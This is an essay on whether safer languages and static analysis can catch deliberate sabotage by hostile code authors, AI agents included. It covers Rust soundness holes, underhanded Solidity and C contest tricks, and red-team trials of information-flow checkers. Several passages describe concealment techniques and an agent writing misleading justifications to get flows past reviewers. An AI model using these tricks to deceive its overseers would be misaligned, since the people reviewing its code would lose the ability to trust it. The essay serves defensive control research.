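In 2018 Ralf Jung, Jacques-Henri Jourdan, Robbert Krebbers and Derek Dreyer published RustBelt, the first machine-checked safety proof for a realistic part of Rust. Most Rust programs depend on libraries that contain unsafe code, so a proof of progress and preservation alone would not have been enough. RustBelt instead defines what each type guarantees at run time and gives a condition to prove for each library with unsafe code. Once someone has proved it, any safe program can use the library without losing the guarantee. Jung and his colleagues proved the condition for several important libraries and, in the process, found a previously unknown error in the standard library's locks, which the Rust project fixed.

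The proof covers a simplified model of Rust, not the compiler people use. The model leaves out most of the trait system (a trait is a set of functions that different types can implement), the automatic clean-up code that runs when a value goes out of scope, and recovery after a panic. Researchers have since found holes in the real system, some involving these features.

*Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports several memory errors that Microsoft's FORGE Lab found by searching the library with an AI system. A program written entirely in safe Rust can trigger some of them. The faulty unsafe code wrongly assumed that other code would not panic, that functions supplied by the user were correct, or that the underlying system would behave as expected. The assumption about the user's functions matters most here, because a hostile author can supply an incorrect one on purpose.

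The compiler's own checks also have holes. jsnell reported on October 13, 2026, in *struct's lifetime requirements can be bypassed via covariant field assignment*, that the compiler accepts some programs whose references break the rules on how long data must last. Owen (2026), in *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means*, writes that such a program can read freed memory and that the Rust project gave the bug high priority. The project also noted that exploiting the bug takes deliberately malicious code, so it is less of a concern for most Rust users than for someone defending against sabotage.

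AI has made these holes easier to find. Anthropic's red team asked Claude to prove that safe Rust is type-safe and treated every failure of the proof as a possible bug. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this produced dozens of counterexamples, one only five lines long. An agent that writes Rust may therefore be able to find a hole that nobody has published. Banning unsafe code still protects very well against accidents and clumsy sabotage, but it does not prove that a capable and hostile author has left no memory error.

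The Rust Project's *Stabilize the next-generation trait solver* lists several older holes that can't be fixed until a new version of the trait solver is ready. The trait solver is the part of the compiler that determines whether a type implements a trait and which code to use. One trait, Send, marks values that can safely move to another thread, so an error in the solver can undermine the protection against data races.

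Rust's next-generation trait solver was close to release by late 2026. In *Enabling the next-generation trait solver on nightly*, the compiler developer lcnr (2026) announced in August that the daily test version of Rust would use the new solver by default. Hexcat's *Monthly updates* (2026) reports a proposal to include it in Rust 1.101, which releases.rs' *Rust Versions* lists for December 24, 2026. The release alone will not close the remaining holes, which lcnr expects to fix after the team has removed the old solver.

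The replacement also carries some risk because it is, according to lcnr, the largest single change to the compiler since Rust's first release. The new solver can sometimes accept a circular argument, in which a type implements a trait if it implements that trait. Alden (2026) explains in *Rust's next-generation trait solver* that the developers at first allowed this only for a few built-in traits, because the correctness of the whole type system depends on the solver.

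### The Underhanded Solidity Contest

Solidity is a typed language for smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on blockchains such as Ethereum. Its designers have unusually good evidence of how programmers can use it to mislead people, because they have studied four contests in which entrants tried to do so.

Nick Johnson organized the first Underhanded Solidity Coding Contest in 2017, and its theme was the sale of new digital tokens. Entries scored higher if they were short and clean, and if the author could plausibly pass off the bug as a mistake. Misleading the reader about a name counted as much as exploiting the language itself. The announcement, which Stalder (2017) reposted to a mailing list, described the aim as "simply to pass inspection by a human."

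Many entrants reused the names of built-in values such as "now", which gave the current time. A reader who sees "now" in a deadline check will assume it means the time, but in these contracts it could be a variable the author had set. Wheeler quotes Christian Reitwiessner, who led Solidity's development, as saying that the team had added warnings shortly before the contest but that the solution was not yet complete. The Solidity (2017) release notes for version 0.4.14 list a warning of this kind. Three years later, version 0.7.0 removed "now" from the language (Solidity, 2020). The contest may not have been the reason, since the developers also objected that the name suggested the time changes during a transaction.

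Another common trick in 2017 was to send money to a contract in a way that bypassed the function meant to record it. Reitwiessner said this was hard to solve through the language, but the developers concluded that an automatic theorem prover could detect some of the attacks. They have since built a checker of that kind into the compiler.

Solidity 0.5.0, released in 2018, made programmers write out many choices that had been implicit. The Solidity documentation includes an old contract that the new compiler rejects, in which one line converts an eight-byte value directly into a four-byte number and silently drops the first four bytes. Under the new rules, the programmer must shorten the value before converting it, so a reader can see which bytes the program keeps. The documentation does not mention the contest, so this change may have had other causes.

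The link is explicit for the 2020 Underhanded Solidity Contest, which the Solidity team ran. The winning contract let its owner propose new code that was supposed to take effect a month later. According to *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest* (Heintel, 2020), its only suspicious feature was that it stored the date as a month and a day. A comment in the contract contained invisible Unicode characters that reverse the direction of text. The month and day appeared in the right order on the screen, but the compiler read them swapped, so the new code took effect much earlier. Thirteen days after announcing the winner, the team released version 0.7.6 of the compiler, which rejects any comment or string that fails to restore the direction of the text (Solidity, 2020). Other languages have added similar checks, such as the one described in Dart's *text_direction_code_point_in_comment*.

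Version 0.8.0 of Solidity made arithmetic stop with an error on overflow (Solidity, 2020), so one entrant in a 2022 contest had to use the bit-shift operators instead, which still discard digits without an error. The judges gave the entry an honourable mention but noted that these operators are rare enough to make a reader suspicious.

The winner in 2022 needed nothing odd. Tynan Richards submitted an exchange whose administrator earns a fee on trades and can change it with this line:

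```
emit AdminFeeChanged(retireOldAdminFee(), setNewAdminFee(newAdminFee));
```

The line calls two functions as it records the change in a log. The left-hand call pays out the fees earned so far and starts a seven-day wait before the next payment, so that customers who dislike the new fee can leave. The right-hand call sets the new fee. Most programmers would expect the left-hand call to run first, but Solidity leaves the order unspecified, and for log entries of this type the compiler ran the right-hand one first. The contract therefore calculated the payment with the new fee, before the wait had begun. The fee had no upper limit, so the administrator could take everything in the exchange.

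Heintel (2022) reports in *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest 2022* that none of the judges found the trick without reading the author's explanation, though they found seven lesser weaknesses in the same contract. The code passed type checking because both functions return numbers and the log entry takes two numbers. Heintel adds that a good unit test would have exposed the trick, as would a fuzzer, which runs a program on many random inputs.

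Richards worked at the security firm ChainSecurity and had studied this behaviour for a thesis. ChainSecurity's *Beware of Undefined Behavior!* (2022) explains that a newer version of the compilation process, experimental at the time, was designed to work from left to right but did not guarantee that order. Rust fixes the order of such calls as left to right, so this trick would not work there.

The 2024 theme was transient storage, a kind of memory that Ethereum clears after each transaction. According to the contest's site, Solidity (2024), entrants could reach it only through inline assembly. These low-level instructions avoid many of the compiler's checks, much as unsafe blocks do in Rust. OpenZeppelin's *Web3 Security Auditor's 2024 Rewind* cites one of the entries when it warns that workarounds for storing complex data there give up type safety. The type system did not yet cover the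 new feature. The site also warned entrants that assembly without a clear reason would look suspicious.

### Does a safer language make deception harder?

Wheeler cites Joe Walker, who argued in 2005 that a few tricks dominated the Underhanded C Contest, mainly memory errors and using = instead of ==, and that Java prevents many of them. Later results partly support this. In the 2015 winner, for example, a number type had different sizes in two files, which Rust's compiler would reject. But Walker also discussed ways to write underhanded code in Java.

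Arguably, a safer language removes only the tricks that depend on the language. As a rough check, stricter language rules would have stopped two of the eight ranked entries from the 2020 and 2022 Solidity contests, the ones that relied on reversed text and the order of calls. Better types could have stopped the entry that came fifth in 2020. It used a library function that returns address zero when a signature is invalid, and the contract accepted zero as a real address. In Rust, the library could return either an address or an error, and the compiler would make the caller deal with the error before using the address.

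The 2020 runner-up used a fixed location in storage, and a comment falsely described how the author had calculated it. No compiler checks comments, but a reviewer with a list of all low-level storage accesses would have known to recalculate the location. The other four entries exploited the way Ethereum deletes and replaces contracts, or flaws in how the program identified assets and signed orders. The same ideas would work in almost any language.

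So a stricter language might have blocked three of the eight and pointed a reviewer to a fourth. The sample is small and judges reward originality, so the share of real sabotage that a stricter language would block could be quite different. Wheeler expects reviewers to catch more of the remaining attacks once the easy tricks are gone. That seems plausible, because reviewers could focus on what the program does instead of how the compiler interprets it, but nobody has measured it.

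Rust has no similar record. An Underhanded Rust Contest was announced in December 2016, and its deadline was later extended to March 2017, but as of 2020 Wheeler had found no winners or sample entries. Underhanded Rust may be hard to write, or few people may have tried.

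## Tracking where information goes, and a trial against 57 Trojans

An information-flow analysis tracks which data is secret, which Rust's ordinary types do not do. It follows how one piece of data influences another, whether the program copies the data or makes a decision based on it, and warns if a secret can affect something an outsider can see. A hostile author often wants a program to send data to the wrong place, and a defender can forbid that without specifying what else the program should do.

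### Noninterference

The standard property is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. Divide a program's inputs and outputs into secret ones and public ones, where "public" means that an outsider may see them. Let P(l, h) be the public outputs of program P when its public inputs are l and its secret inputs are h. The program has the property if

P(l, h₁) = P(l, h₂) for all l, h₁ and h₂,

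so any two runs that agree on the public inputs also agree on the public outputs.

Unlike a run-time error, which can be demonstrated in one run, a leak takes two runs to demonstrate. Suppose a program prints 7 when the secret is 7. It may have printed the secret, or it may print 7 every time. Someone who sees only the output has to change the secret and run the program again to find out which. Intervals like those Eva calculates don't always show whether there is a leak either, because an output that lies in [0, 9] on every run may still depend on the secret.

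Most tools label the data instead of comparing runs directly, which lets them check one line of code at a time. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Static Program Analysis for Reliable, Trusted Apps* (2017) describes a simple version with two labels, High for secret and Low for public. The type checker treats any result computed from a High value as High, and it rejects any assignment of a High value to a Low variable. As long as the program makes no decisions based on secrets, its Low variables then depend only on public data and hold the same values in both runs.

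Labels cause false alarms too. For example, secret − secret is always 0, but the checker treats the result as High.

### Leaks through decisions

A tool that follows only copying will miss some leaks. Ernst, Just and colleagues (2014) give an example in *Collaborative Verification of Information Flow for a High-Assurance App Store*, here slightly shortened:

```
long card = getCC();
for (long i = 0; i < MAX; i++) {
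    if (i == card) {
        sendToInternet(i);
    }
}
```

The program counts up from 0 in the variable i and sends i to the Internet when it equals the user's credit card number. It never copies the card number. Because i comes only from constants in the program, a tool that follows only copying would label it Low. But runs with different card numbers send different numbers, which violates noninterference. Computer scientists call this kind of leak an implicit flow.

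In 1977 Dorothy and Peter Denning proposed treating everything inside a branch as dependent on the branch's condition. Write Low ≤ High for the order of the labels. If the assignment x = e is inside a branch with condition c, it must satisfy both

label(e) ≤ label(x) and label(c) ≤ label(x).

Sending a number to the Internet counts as assigning it to a Low variable. In the loop above, the condition is High because it depends on the card number, so the analyzer rejects the program. Dennis Volpano, Geoffrey Smith and Cynthia Irvine later turned this approach into a type system and proved it sound.

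The rule applies to every statement in the branch and in every function that the branch calls, so it raises many false alarms, often far from the condition that caused them.

### Declassification and timing

Strict noninterference would forbid many useful programs. A login page, for example, has to show whether the password was right, which depends on the secret stored password. Programmers therefore use declassification, which means marking the places where a program may release information that the rules would otherwise block. The guarantee then covers everything except the marked places, and someone has to check that each one releases no more than it should.

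Programmers also use declassification to silence false alarms. In slides for a 2014 conference talk, Ernst and colleagues show an array that holds the phone's location in its first position and a text message in its second. The checker keeps one label for the whole array, so it warns that the first element might contain a text message. The programmer knows the first element is always a location, so they mark the line to silence the warning and add a comment explaining why. If the comment is false, the mark hides a real leak.

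Noninterference normally ignores timing, because its definition compares outputs and doesn't count running time as one. For example, a password check might compare letters one at a time and stop at the first mismatch. It shows the same error message for every wrong password, but takes slightly longer when more of the first letters are right. Most information-flow type systems also ignore whether the program finishes. Ernst and colleagues explicitly exclude timing and battery drain, so their guarantee doesn't cover a timing leak planted by a saboteur.

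### A checker for Android apps

The closest public test of whether a sound analysis can stop a hostile author used the Information Flow Type-checker (IFT). Researchers at the University of Washington built IFT for Android apps written in Java, as part of SPARTA, a project funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

Ernst and colleagues had in mind an app store for users such as government departments and hospitals, which might pay more for stronger guarantees. The developer gives the store the app's source code with labels in it, as well as a flow policy, which is a list of permitted flows that averaged six lines in their experiments. For example, a policy might contain these two lines:

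```
READ_SMS -> FILESYSTEM
LOCATION -> INTERNET("maps.google.com")
```

The app may then save text messages to a file and send the phone's location to one map server. IFT forbids every flow the policy does not list.

A label on a variable lists the sources its value may have come from and the sinks, or destinations, it may go to. The program can assign a value to another variable only if that variable's label lists at least the same sources and no additional sinks, so a value cannot lose a source or gain a sink as it moves through the program. IFT infers most labels inside functions. It does not rely on the developer or the developer's labels being trustworthy, because a wrong label leads to a type error.

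Android's permissions are much cruder. If a user lets an app read the location and use the Internet, the app can combine the two in any way. A camera app might need the location to tag pictures and the Internet to share them, but the user would not expect it to send the location to an advertiser. IFT also adds 26 sources and sinks to Android's 145 permissions, including random numbers, the time of day, the system log and constants in the program's text. Constants matter because a malicious developer chooses them, and one can be the phone number of an expensive text service.

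If a policy lets an app write typed input to a file and send files to the Internet, the app can combine the two flows to send typed input to the Internet. IFT requires the policy to list this combined flow too, so that an auditor will see it.

IFT treats every condition as a sink and warns whenever sensitive data reaches one, instead of using the Dennings' rule for implicit flows. A person then has to decide whether the branch leaks anything, because IFT does not prove it either way. Ernst and colleagues say their auditors found this easier, because they could often decide from the condition alone. For instance, a test of whether a value is missing usually reveals nothing sensitive.

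### The red-team trial

DARPA hired five companies as Red Teams, groups that play the attacker. Nearly all of the 20 people involved were full-time security analysts. They had IFT's source code, its documentation and the researchers' own analysis of its weaknesses.

The companies wrote 72 apps totaling 576,000 lines of code. Fifty-seven of the apps were Trojans, which hide harmful behavior behind a useful function. Some imitated malware that the companies had found in a survey of real attacks, and others targeted IFT's limitations. The University of Washington team had no control over the companies and did not know what they were writing. It received the apps in five batches over eight months and had a few hours or days to analyze each batch. The companies saw the results for the first three batches and used them to make later Trojans harder to find.

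This is a much tougher test than the one NIST gave Astrée and Eva, because nobody had tried to hide the faults in NIST's programs. It also resembles the situation of an AI agent that can read a project's scanner and its documentation.

The list of Trojans that Ernst and colleagues published gives these totals:

| Where the harm lay | Trojans | Caught by IFT |
|---|---|---|
| A flow between two ordinary Android permissions | 19 | 19 |
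| A flow involving one of IFT's added sources or sinks | 17 | 17 |
| A flow that only a more specific label reveals, such as a particular web address | 11 | 9 |
| Not in information flow | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 57 | 45 |

IFT thus caught 45 of the 47 Trojans whose harm lay in information flow, or the 96% that Ernst and colleagues report. They also say that it caught 82% of all the Trojans, but 45 out of 57 is 79%. Their figure fits 47 out of 57, so it probably includes the two that IFT missed but a planned extension would have caught. The Air Force Research Laboratory's final report on the project repeats both percentages and the same list. The slides give the undetected share of the 47 as 4%, or two apps, so 79% seems to be the right figure for the version that the companies attacked.

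Several of the Trojans show why the policy must be so detailed. One game had good reasons to read stored photographs, which it used as pictures, and to access the Internet, where it posted high scores, but it also uploaded the photographs. A navigation app sent the user's location to maps.google.com, as it should, but also to the attacker's domain, maps.google-cc.com. A checker limited to Android's own permissions could have described the problem in the game but not the one in the navigation app. By this measure, such a checker could have caught at most 19 of the 47.

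Tracking information flow also revealed some harm that didn't involve secrets. Two calculators let random numbers influence the display, which a legitimate calculator of this kind doesn't need to do, so they sometimes gave wrong answers. An RSS reader, which alerts users to new articles, made the phone vibrate at random. In two other apps, the harmful action involved no forbidden flow, but a text message containing certain characters triggered it. IFT caught both because data from a text message reached a condition in the code. The companies had also used the time of day, the location and random numbers as triggers, but they stopped when they saw how easily the warnings exposed them.

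In eight apps, IFT also found flaws that the companies had not noticed. One app sent the phone's identification number to a server as part of a location record. Another stored passwords unencrypted where other apps could read them.

### What IFT missed

IFT missed two leaks because its policies specify only where data starts and ends up. One app was supposed to encrypt messages before emailing them, and the other was supposed to encrypt passwords before storing them. Both policies had to permit the flow and had no way to require encryption first. Ernst and colleagues planned to let policies specify intermediate steps, which they say would have raised the detection rate for information-flow Trojans to 100%. They also wanted conditional policies, such as one that lets an app send microphone audio only while the user presses a "transmit" button.

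The other ten misses are more serious, because better labels would not help. Four of these apps drained the battery, three slowed the phone down, two corrupted data, and one tricked users into tapping something by mistake. One of the two that corrupted data was a backup app that swapped digits in phone numbers as it saved them. A backup app has to copy phone numbers to a file, so its policy should allow that flow. Unlike the calculators, whose errors came from an input they had no reason to use, the backup app used only the right input. To catch the swapped digits, a defender needs a specification of what a correct backup contains.

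The 96% comes from a team that could adapt to its attackers, so a fixed tool might have done worse. The researchers kept improving IFT between batches, and they added random numbers and the time of day as sources in response to the companies' apps. Ernst and colleagues say that IFT may have become tuned to these five companies' Trojans.

None of the companies used implicit flows to leak data, either because it was too hard or because they didn't think of it. So the trial did not test how well human reviewers would spot a leak like the credit-card loop, even though IFT relies on reviewers most for this kind of flow.

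### The control team

For the third and fifth batches, DARPA also paid a control team to look for malware without IFT. Its four PhD students had about the same experience as the researchers, averaging 11 years with Java and half a year with Android. The control team used other static and dynamic analysis tools, while the University of Washington team used IFT and some simple tools that search for suspicious code.

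| Batch | Team | Average time per app | Apps classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | Control | 9.5 hours | 60% |
| Third | IFT | 42 minutes | 80% |
| Fifth | Control | 2.3 hours | 63% |
| Fifth | IFT | 1.25 hours | 75% |

According to the slides, the two batches contained 18 apps, of which 13 were malicious. The percentages fit batches of ten and eight apps, in which case the IFT team classified 14 of the 18 correctly and the control team 11. Calling every app malicious would have got 13 right. The gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence, but the time saved is considerable, particularly in the third batch.

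The IFT team's 75% and 80% are lower than the headline 96% partly because they cover every app in the batch, including harmless ones and Trojans whose harm did not involve information flow. They are probably a better guide to what a small team with a deadline would achieve on code that nobody has labelled in advance.

### DroidSafe and later work

Another team in the same DARPA programme, led by researchers at MIT, built DroidSafe, which analyzes Android apps without labels from the developer. Gordon, Kim and colleagues presented it in February 2015 in *Information-Flow Analysis of Android Applications in DroidSafe*. Three Red Teams had inserted 69 malicious flows into 24 apps, trying either to evade static analysis or to make it raise large numbers of false alarms. DroidSafe found all 69 flows, while the best earlier system, which combined the tools FlowDroid and IccTA, found 6.

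The difference came largely from how well each tool modelled Android. An app constantly hands control to the operating system, which calls the app back in an order that depends on the user and the phone. If a tool's model leaves out some of the possible orders, an attacker can hide a flow there. The DroidSafe team built a model of about 1.3 million lines, mostly from Android's own code. Even an analyzer that applies its rules perfectly can miss a theft if the stolen data isn't marked as sensitive. The team went through Android's functions by hand and found 4,051 sensitive sources and 2,116 sinks. They had first tried a tool that finds these automatically, but it missed 53% of the source calls and 32% of the sink calls in the malicious flows.

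DroidSafe is not fully sound. The 2015 version did not check for implicit flows, and it could miss flows through native code, which is compiled for the phone's processor rather than written in Java. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *DroidSafe* (2016), the project's final report, adds an analysis of implicit flows.

Defenders did much worse in a live exercise in Pittsburgh in April 2014. Seven research teams from the DARPA programme had five hours to examine four apps, three of them malicious, and had to describe the trigger and effect of anything harmful. Gordon and colleagues report in their talk slides that the DroidSafe team classified two of the three malicious apps correctly. The other six teams, which they do not name, averaged 0.17, which works out to one correct classification in 18 attempts. Three apps are too few to rank the tools. But the teams had mature tools of their own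 and at least three years of experience with Android apps or malware, so the earlier result of 45 out of 47 may not carry over to other attackers and tighter deadlines.

The SPARTA team's later work dealt with false alarms. Many Android apps use reflection, which lets a program choose a function by name while it runs, and intents, which are messages between parts of an app or between apps. A sound analyzer that cannot tell which function or message the program will use has to assume the worst. *Static Program Analysis for Reliable, Trusted Apps* reports results for ten open-source apps. When IFT made the worst-case assumption about both features, an average of only 0.24% of the flows it reported were real. A version that made the best-case assumption raised no false alarms, but it missed 5% of the real flows, and an attacker could deliberately put a leak among those.

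The researchers then added analyses that determine which functions and messages a program can use. With these, IFT reported every real flow in the ten apps and no false ones, although developers had to write some extra labels. The researchers had excluded apps with more than 15,000 lines, and their message analysis assumed that the apps contained no native code. Within those limits, the experiment suggests that a sound tool can become precise enough to use if its makers put enough work into handling the program features that cause false reports.

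The Checker Framework project, which hosts SPARTA, last updated its page on the system in April 2016. No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with the 57 Trojans since then, with either human attackers or AI agents.

### What it costs

To measure the effort involved, Ernst and colleagues had five team members label 11 apps totaling 9,437 lines of code. They added 580 labels, about 6 per 100 lines. This took 26 hours, mostly because they had never seen the apps and had to work out what the code did. They also needed 26 declassifications, fewer than 3 per 1,000 lines, to silence false alarms.

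Two graduate students who had never used IFT then acted as the store's auditors. Each first read an app's description, wrote down the flows the app should need and compared them with the developer's policy. They then checked every declassification and the 213 of the apps' 789 conditions that used sensitive data. The whole audit took about 30 minutes per 1,000 lines of code. The auditors accepted the ten harmless apps and rejected the malicious one, a 141-line photo-sharing app.

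An AI agent can write the labels as it writes the code, and because IFT checks them, it doesn't matter much whether the agent is trustworthy. Astrée and Eva, by contrast, accept the stubs they need without checking them. But making code easier to write doesn't make it faster to audit. At 30 minutes per 1,000 lines, auditing an agent that produces 10,000 lines a day would take five hours a day.

### Who judges the policy

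A human has to decide whether the flow policy is reasonable, and this was sometimes hard even when the developers were honest. The auditors said many flows surprised them but turned out to be necessary, and they asked for clearer guidelines on what to accept. They rejected only one justification for declassification, and the developer corrected it.

Ernst and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious developer could write a misleading explanation for a flow or a declassification. The trial did not test this, because the companies' apps came without policies, labels or justifications. The researchers instead compared the flows they found with a few sentences describing each app. One company did explain that its app needed the Internet to update itself automatically, and the researchers rejected no app for the permissions it requested. An AI agent can write a fluent justification for almost any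 flow, so the untested review of justifications may well be the weakest part of the method.

If an agent writes the code, the software's owner should therefore write the flow policy, preferably before the agent starts. A six-line policy takes little work, and the owner knows better than an outside auditor what the program is for. If the agent later asks to allow another flow, the owner can treat the request as a change to the program's purpose rather than a technical detail. Declassifications need the same sign-off as unsafe blocks in Rust, and whoever signs off should read the code before the agent's explanation.

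## What the Underhanded C Contest and similar contests show

Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest had to get their code past a human reader, whereas the companies in the DARPA trial wrote their Trojans to get past a tool. Scott Craver, an engineering professor at Binghamton University, ran the contest from 2005 to 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015. Each year he set a simple programming task and a harm the program should secretly cause. The contest's *About* page gives the main goal as source code that "easily passes visual inspection by other programmers."

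Craver published explanations of the best entries, so readers can work out which property each entry's code breaks and what kind of analysis could have checked it.

### Rules and judging

Short, readable programs scored higher because it is harder to hide something in them. Entrants also gained points if the bug would pass for an honest mistake once found, and if the code still looked innocent with syntax highlighting. Typing the letter l for the digit 1 counted as much as a clever abuse of memory. Craver gave extra points for humor and spite, such as putting the bug inside an error-checking routine.

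According to *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (XcottCraver, 2016), the rules required entrants to explain their trick in a separate file so that the judges could first read the code without knowing what the trick was. Unlike a reviewer at work, the judges knew that every entry contained a trick. Even so, Craver, who posts as XcottCraver, spent some time staring at a very short entry in 2014 and could not find the bug.

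The 2008 contest drew over 100 entries (XcottCraver 2009, *2008 Winners*), and the 2013 contest drew over 40 (XcottCraver 2014, *2013 Winners*). The 2015 contest also drew over 40. Its sponsor was the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction. The task came from arms control, a field that has no standards for writing or reviewing its software, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*.

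The rules don't mention static analyzers, but entrants did take compilers into account. Linus Åkesson, who entered several times, notes that his 2013 entry (Åkesson) compiles without warnings under GCC's common warning settings.

### The eight tasks

The Underhanded C Contest's website describes the tasks and winning code on the pages *2005*, *2006*, *2007*, *2008*, *2009*, *The 2013 Challenge* and *2014*. For 2013, the table gives an idea from a runner-up, Gaëtan Leurent, instead of one from the winner, Alex Olson. The 2005 contest had two winning entries, and the table gives the simpler one.

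| Task | Harm demanded | Winning idea | Property it broke | Analysis that could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005: blur or resize an image | Hide a different fingerprint in every image | Part of an array keeps old data about the file | The program never uses a value it has not set | Run-time errors |
| 2006: count the words in a text | Run very slowly on one operating system | The program measures the whole text again for every character | Running time stays below a limit | Only a specification that includes time |
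| 2007: encrypt a file | Leave a small share of files easy to crack | A wrong declaration turns on debugging, which writes the key into the file | Every call fits the function's real type | Types across files and libraries |
| 2008: black out parts of an image | Leave the hidden parts recoverable | Every hidden digit becomes a zero, so the number of digits survives | Output does not depend on hidden pixels | Information flow, including decisions |
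| 2009: look up luggage records | Lose a bag when a clerk types a certain comment | A missing comma creates an overlong word, which overwrites a "delete" flag | No write goes past the end of a field | Run-time errors, if the tool checks each field |
| 2013: measure how closely two members of a social network are connected | Make the author seem close to other members | Undefined behaviour leads the compiler to remove a safety check (runner-up) | The program has no undefined behaviour | Run-time errors |
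| 2014: copy certain posts for a secret government request | Tip off the user | An audit routine writes too many records and alters the user's account | No write goes past the end of an array | Run-time errors |
| 2015: compare the scan of a warhead with a reference | Accept a fake warhead | Two files disagree about the size of a number | All files agree on each function's type | Types across files |

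The last column is inferred from what the tools' makers say their tools check. Nobody appears to have published a run of a sound analyzer on any entry to this contest. The closest published test is Cuoq's run of Eva's predecessor on entries to Regehr's undefined-behaviour contest, whose entrants were not trying to hide anything harmful. Besides the alarm on prefix_sum, the tool raised one on the runner-up, a program that shifts a number's bits left until the number becomes 0.

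Natori Shin's 2005 entry blurred an image with a square array of weights but set only the weights inside a circle. The corners kept whatever the previous function had left in memory, which was data about the file, such as its owner and creation date. Eva should raise an alarm on this code, because Maroneze's list of faults that Eva handles includes variables that were never set. According to the contest's page, automatic source code analysis cannot easily flag this, which may have been true of the compilers of 2005. But Eva might also raise the alarm on a harmless program that fills the whole array, if the analysis cannot determine which elements the loops have set, so a reviewer might dismiss the alarm.

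The 2009 winner, by Sam Blackburn, replaces swear words in the clerk's comment with milder versions. The code is missing a comma between two strings, so C joins them, and one four-letter word gets a nine-character replacement. The longer comment overflows into the next field of the same record and marks the record for deletion. Astrée did not report overflows of this kind in NIST's test, so whether a tool catches this sabotage would depend on how it defines an overflow.

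Bobby Brogan's 2006 winner contains no error. On Windows, it takes about n² steps to process a text of n characters. On Linux, GCC optimizes the program to measure the text's unchanging length only once, so the time grows in proportion to n. The slowdown involves no run-time error, type error or flow of secrets, so to catch it a defender would have to state how long the program may take.

### A redaction that leaks through the number of digits

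The 2008 winner, a 55-line program by John Meacham, blacks out a rectangle in an image. It uses a simple format that stores brightness as decimal numbers written as text, typically from 0 to 255. The program goes through the file one character at a time and replaces every digit inside the rectangle with a 0. A dark value such as 7 becomes 0 and a bright one such as 255 becomes 000, and since both mean zero, the rectangle looks black on the screen. But anyone who opens the file as text can still tell bright areas from dark ones, which could be enough to read black print on white paper. In a comment on Craver's announcement, Meacham said he had a good excuse for working character by character, since it avoided a problem with one of C's input functions.

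A run-time-error analysis would find nothing, because every operation is valid and correctly typed. But the program violates noninterference. Two images that differ only inside the rectangle should produce identical files, but they can produce files of different lengths.

To catch this, an information-flow tool has to track how hidden data affects the program's decisions, as well as where the data is copied. The program checks whether each hidden character is a digit and, if so, writes a constant, so it never copies a hidden digit. The 2015 version of DroidSafe, which did not check for such implicit flows, would presumably have missed the same trick in an Android app. IFT would have warned that hidden data reached a condition, and a person would have had to decide whether that was a problem. The condition looks harmless because it only tests whether a character is a digit, and a program without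 the sabotage would also have to examine hidden characters in this format to find where each number ends. An owner could make the check easier by requiring the program to convert the whole file to numbers first and to write the new file only from those numbers.

A specification would help only if it covered the exact characters in the output file or required that the output not depend on the hidden pixels. Meacham's program satisfies the more obvious specification, that every pixel inside the rectangle must have the value zero in the output.

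### Two files that disagree about a number

In the 2015 task, two countries have agreed to destroy nuclear warheads. An inspector's computer compares a scan of each warhead with a reference scan and outputs only yes or no, so that the inspector learns nothing secret about the design. Contestants had to write the comparison program so that it would accept a fake warhead under conditions the host country could arrange.

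Åkesson won with about 60 lines that follow a standard method of comparing scans. One line in a shared header, a file of declarations for other files to include, sets the size of the numbers:

```
typedef double float_t;
```

This makes float_t an 8-byte number. One of the program's two main files includes the header, but the other gets its definition of float_t from C's mathematics library, where the type is usually a 4-byte number. The first file therefore passes an array of 8-byte numbers to a function that reads them as 4-byte numbers. The function reads only the first half of the scan, and high and low peaks become almost equal in the values it reads. A warhead with only a fraction of the right material can then match the reference.

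C compilers normally translate one file at a time, so they don't detect that the two files give different types for the same function. A type check across files would. Frama-C reads all of a program's files together, so it should detect the mismatch. GCC also has an optional warning for functions defined without an earlier declaration, which should have pointed to the missing header. Both claims are inferences from how the tools work, and nobody has published a test of either on this program.

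A run-time-error analysis is a less certain defense. The function reads only half of the array, so it never goes out of bounds. Under the C standard, reading one number type as another in this way is undefined behaviour, but low-level programs often do it on purpose, so an analyzer built for them may allow it. Information-flow analysis doesn't help, because the answer is supposed to depend on the scan. An attempt to prove that the program computes the stated comparison would rightly fail, provided the prover used the types each file really has.

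According to Åkesson's explanation of the entry, the trick doesn't work on 32-bit Intel machines running Linux, where the library gives float_t a third size. An analyzer given the wrong description of the machine would therefore analyze a program that behaves differently. Åkesson also generated 1,000 artificial materials and a crude forgery of each, containing 10% of the real material. A large proportion of the forgeries failed to fool the detector, but a cheating country could choose the one that works best.

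### NaN, a value that fails every comparison

About a third of the 2015 entries used a special value called NaN, short for "not a number". A program gets NaN when it divides 0 by 0 or takes the square root of a negative number. Later calculations that use a NaN usually give NaN as well, and any test of whether a NaN is smaller or larger than another number comes out false. Craver gives this line as a typical example:

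```
return (detection_score < threshold ? 0 : 1);
```

The program outputs 0 (no) if the score is below the threshold and 1 (yes) otherwise. A NaN score does not count as below the threshold, so the program outputs 1. It would have rejected NaN if it had output 1 only when the score was at least the threshold.

Most of these entries did not reach the short list. Some assumed that the host country could put a NaN into the input, and others divided without first checking for zero, which C programmers tend to notice. Michael Dunphy dealt with the second problem by including a check that does not work. When his function gets a bad value, it sets only its own copy of an error flag, so the flag in the calling code does not change. This looks like careful error handling to a reader, but an analyzer that computes the flag's possible values finds that the caller's flag is always 0, so the check does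 nothing to exclude a zero divisor.

Runner-up Philipp Klenze's entry uses a respectable statistical formula that yields NaN when even one count in the scan approaches 2,000. Craver admired it because real scans can contain such a count. A few tests with smaller counts would miss the problem, but an analyzer has to consider every count in the range the user specifies.

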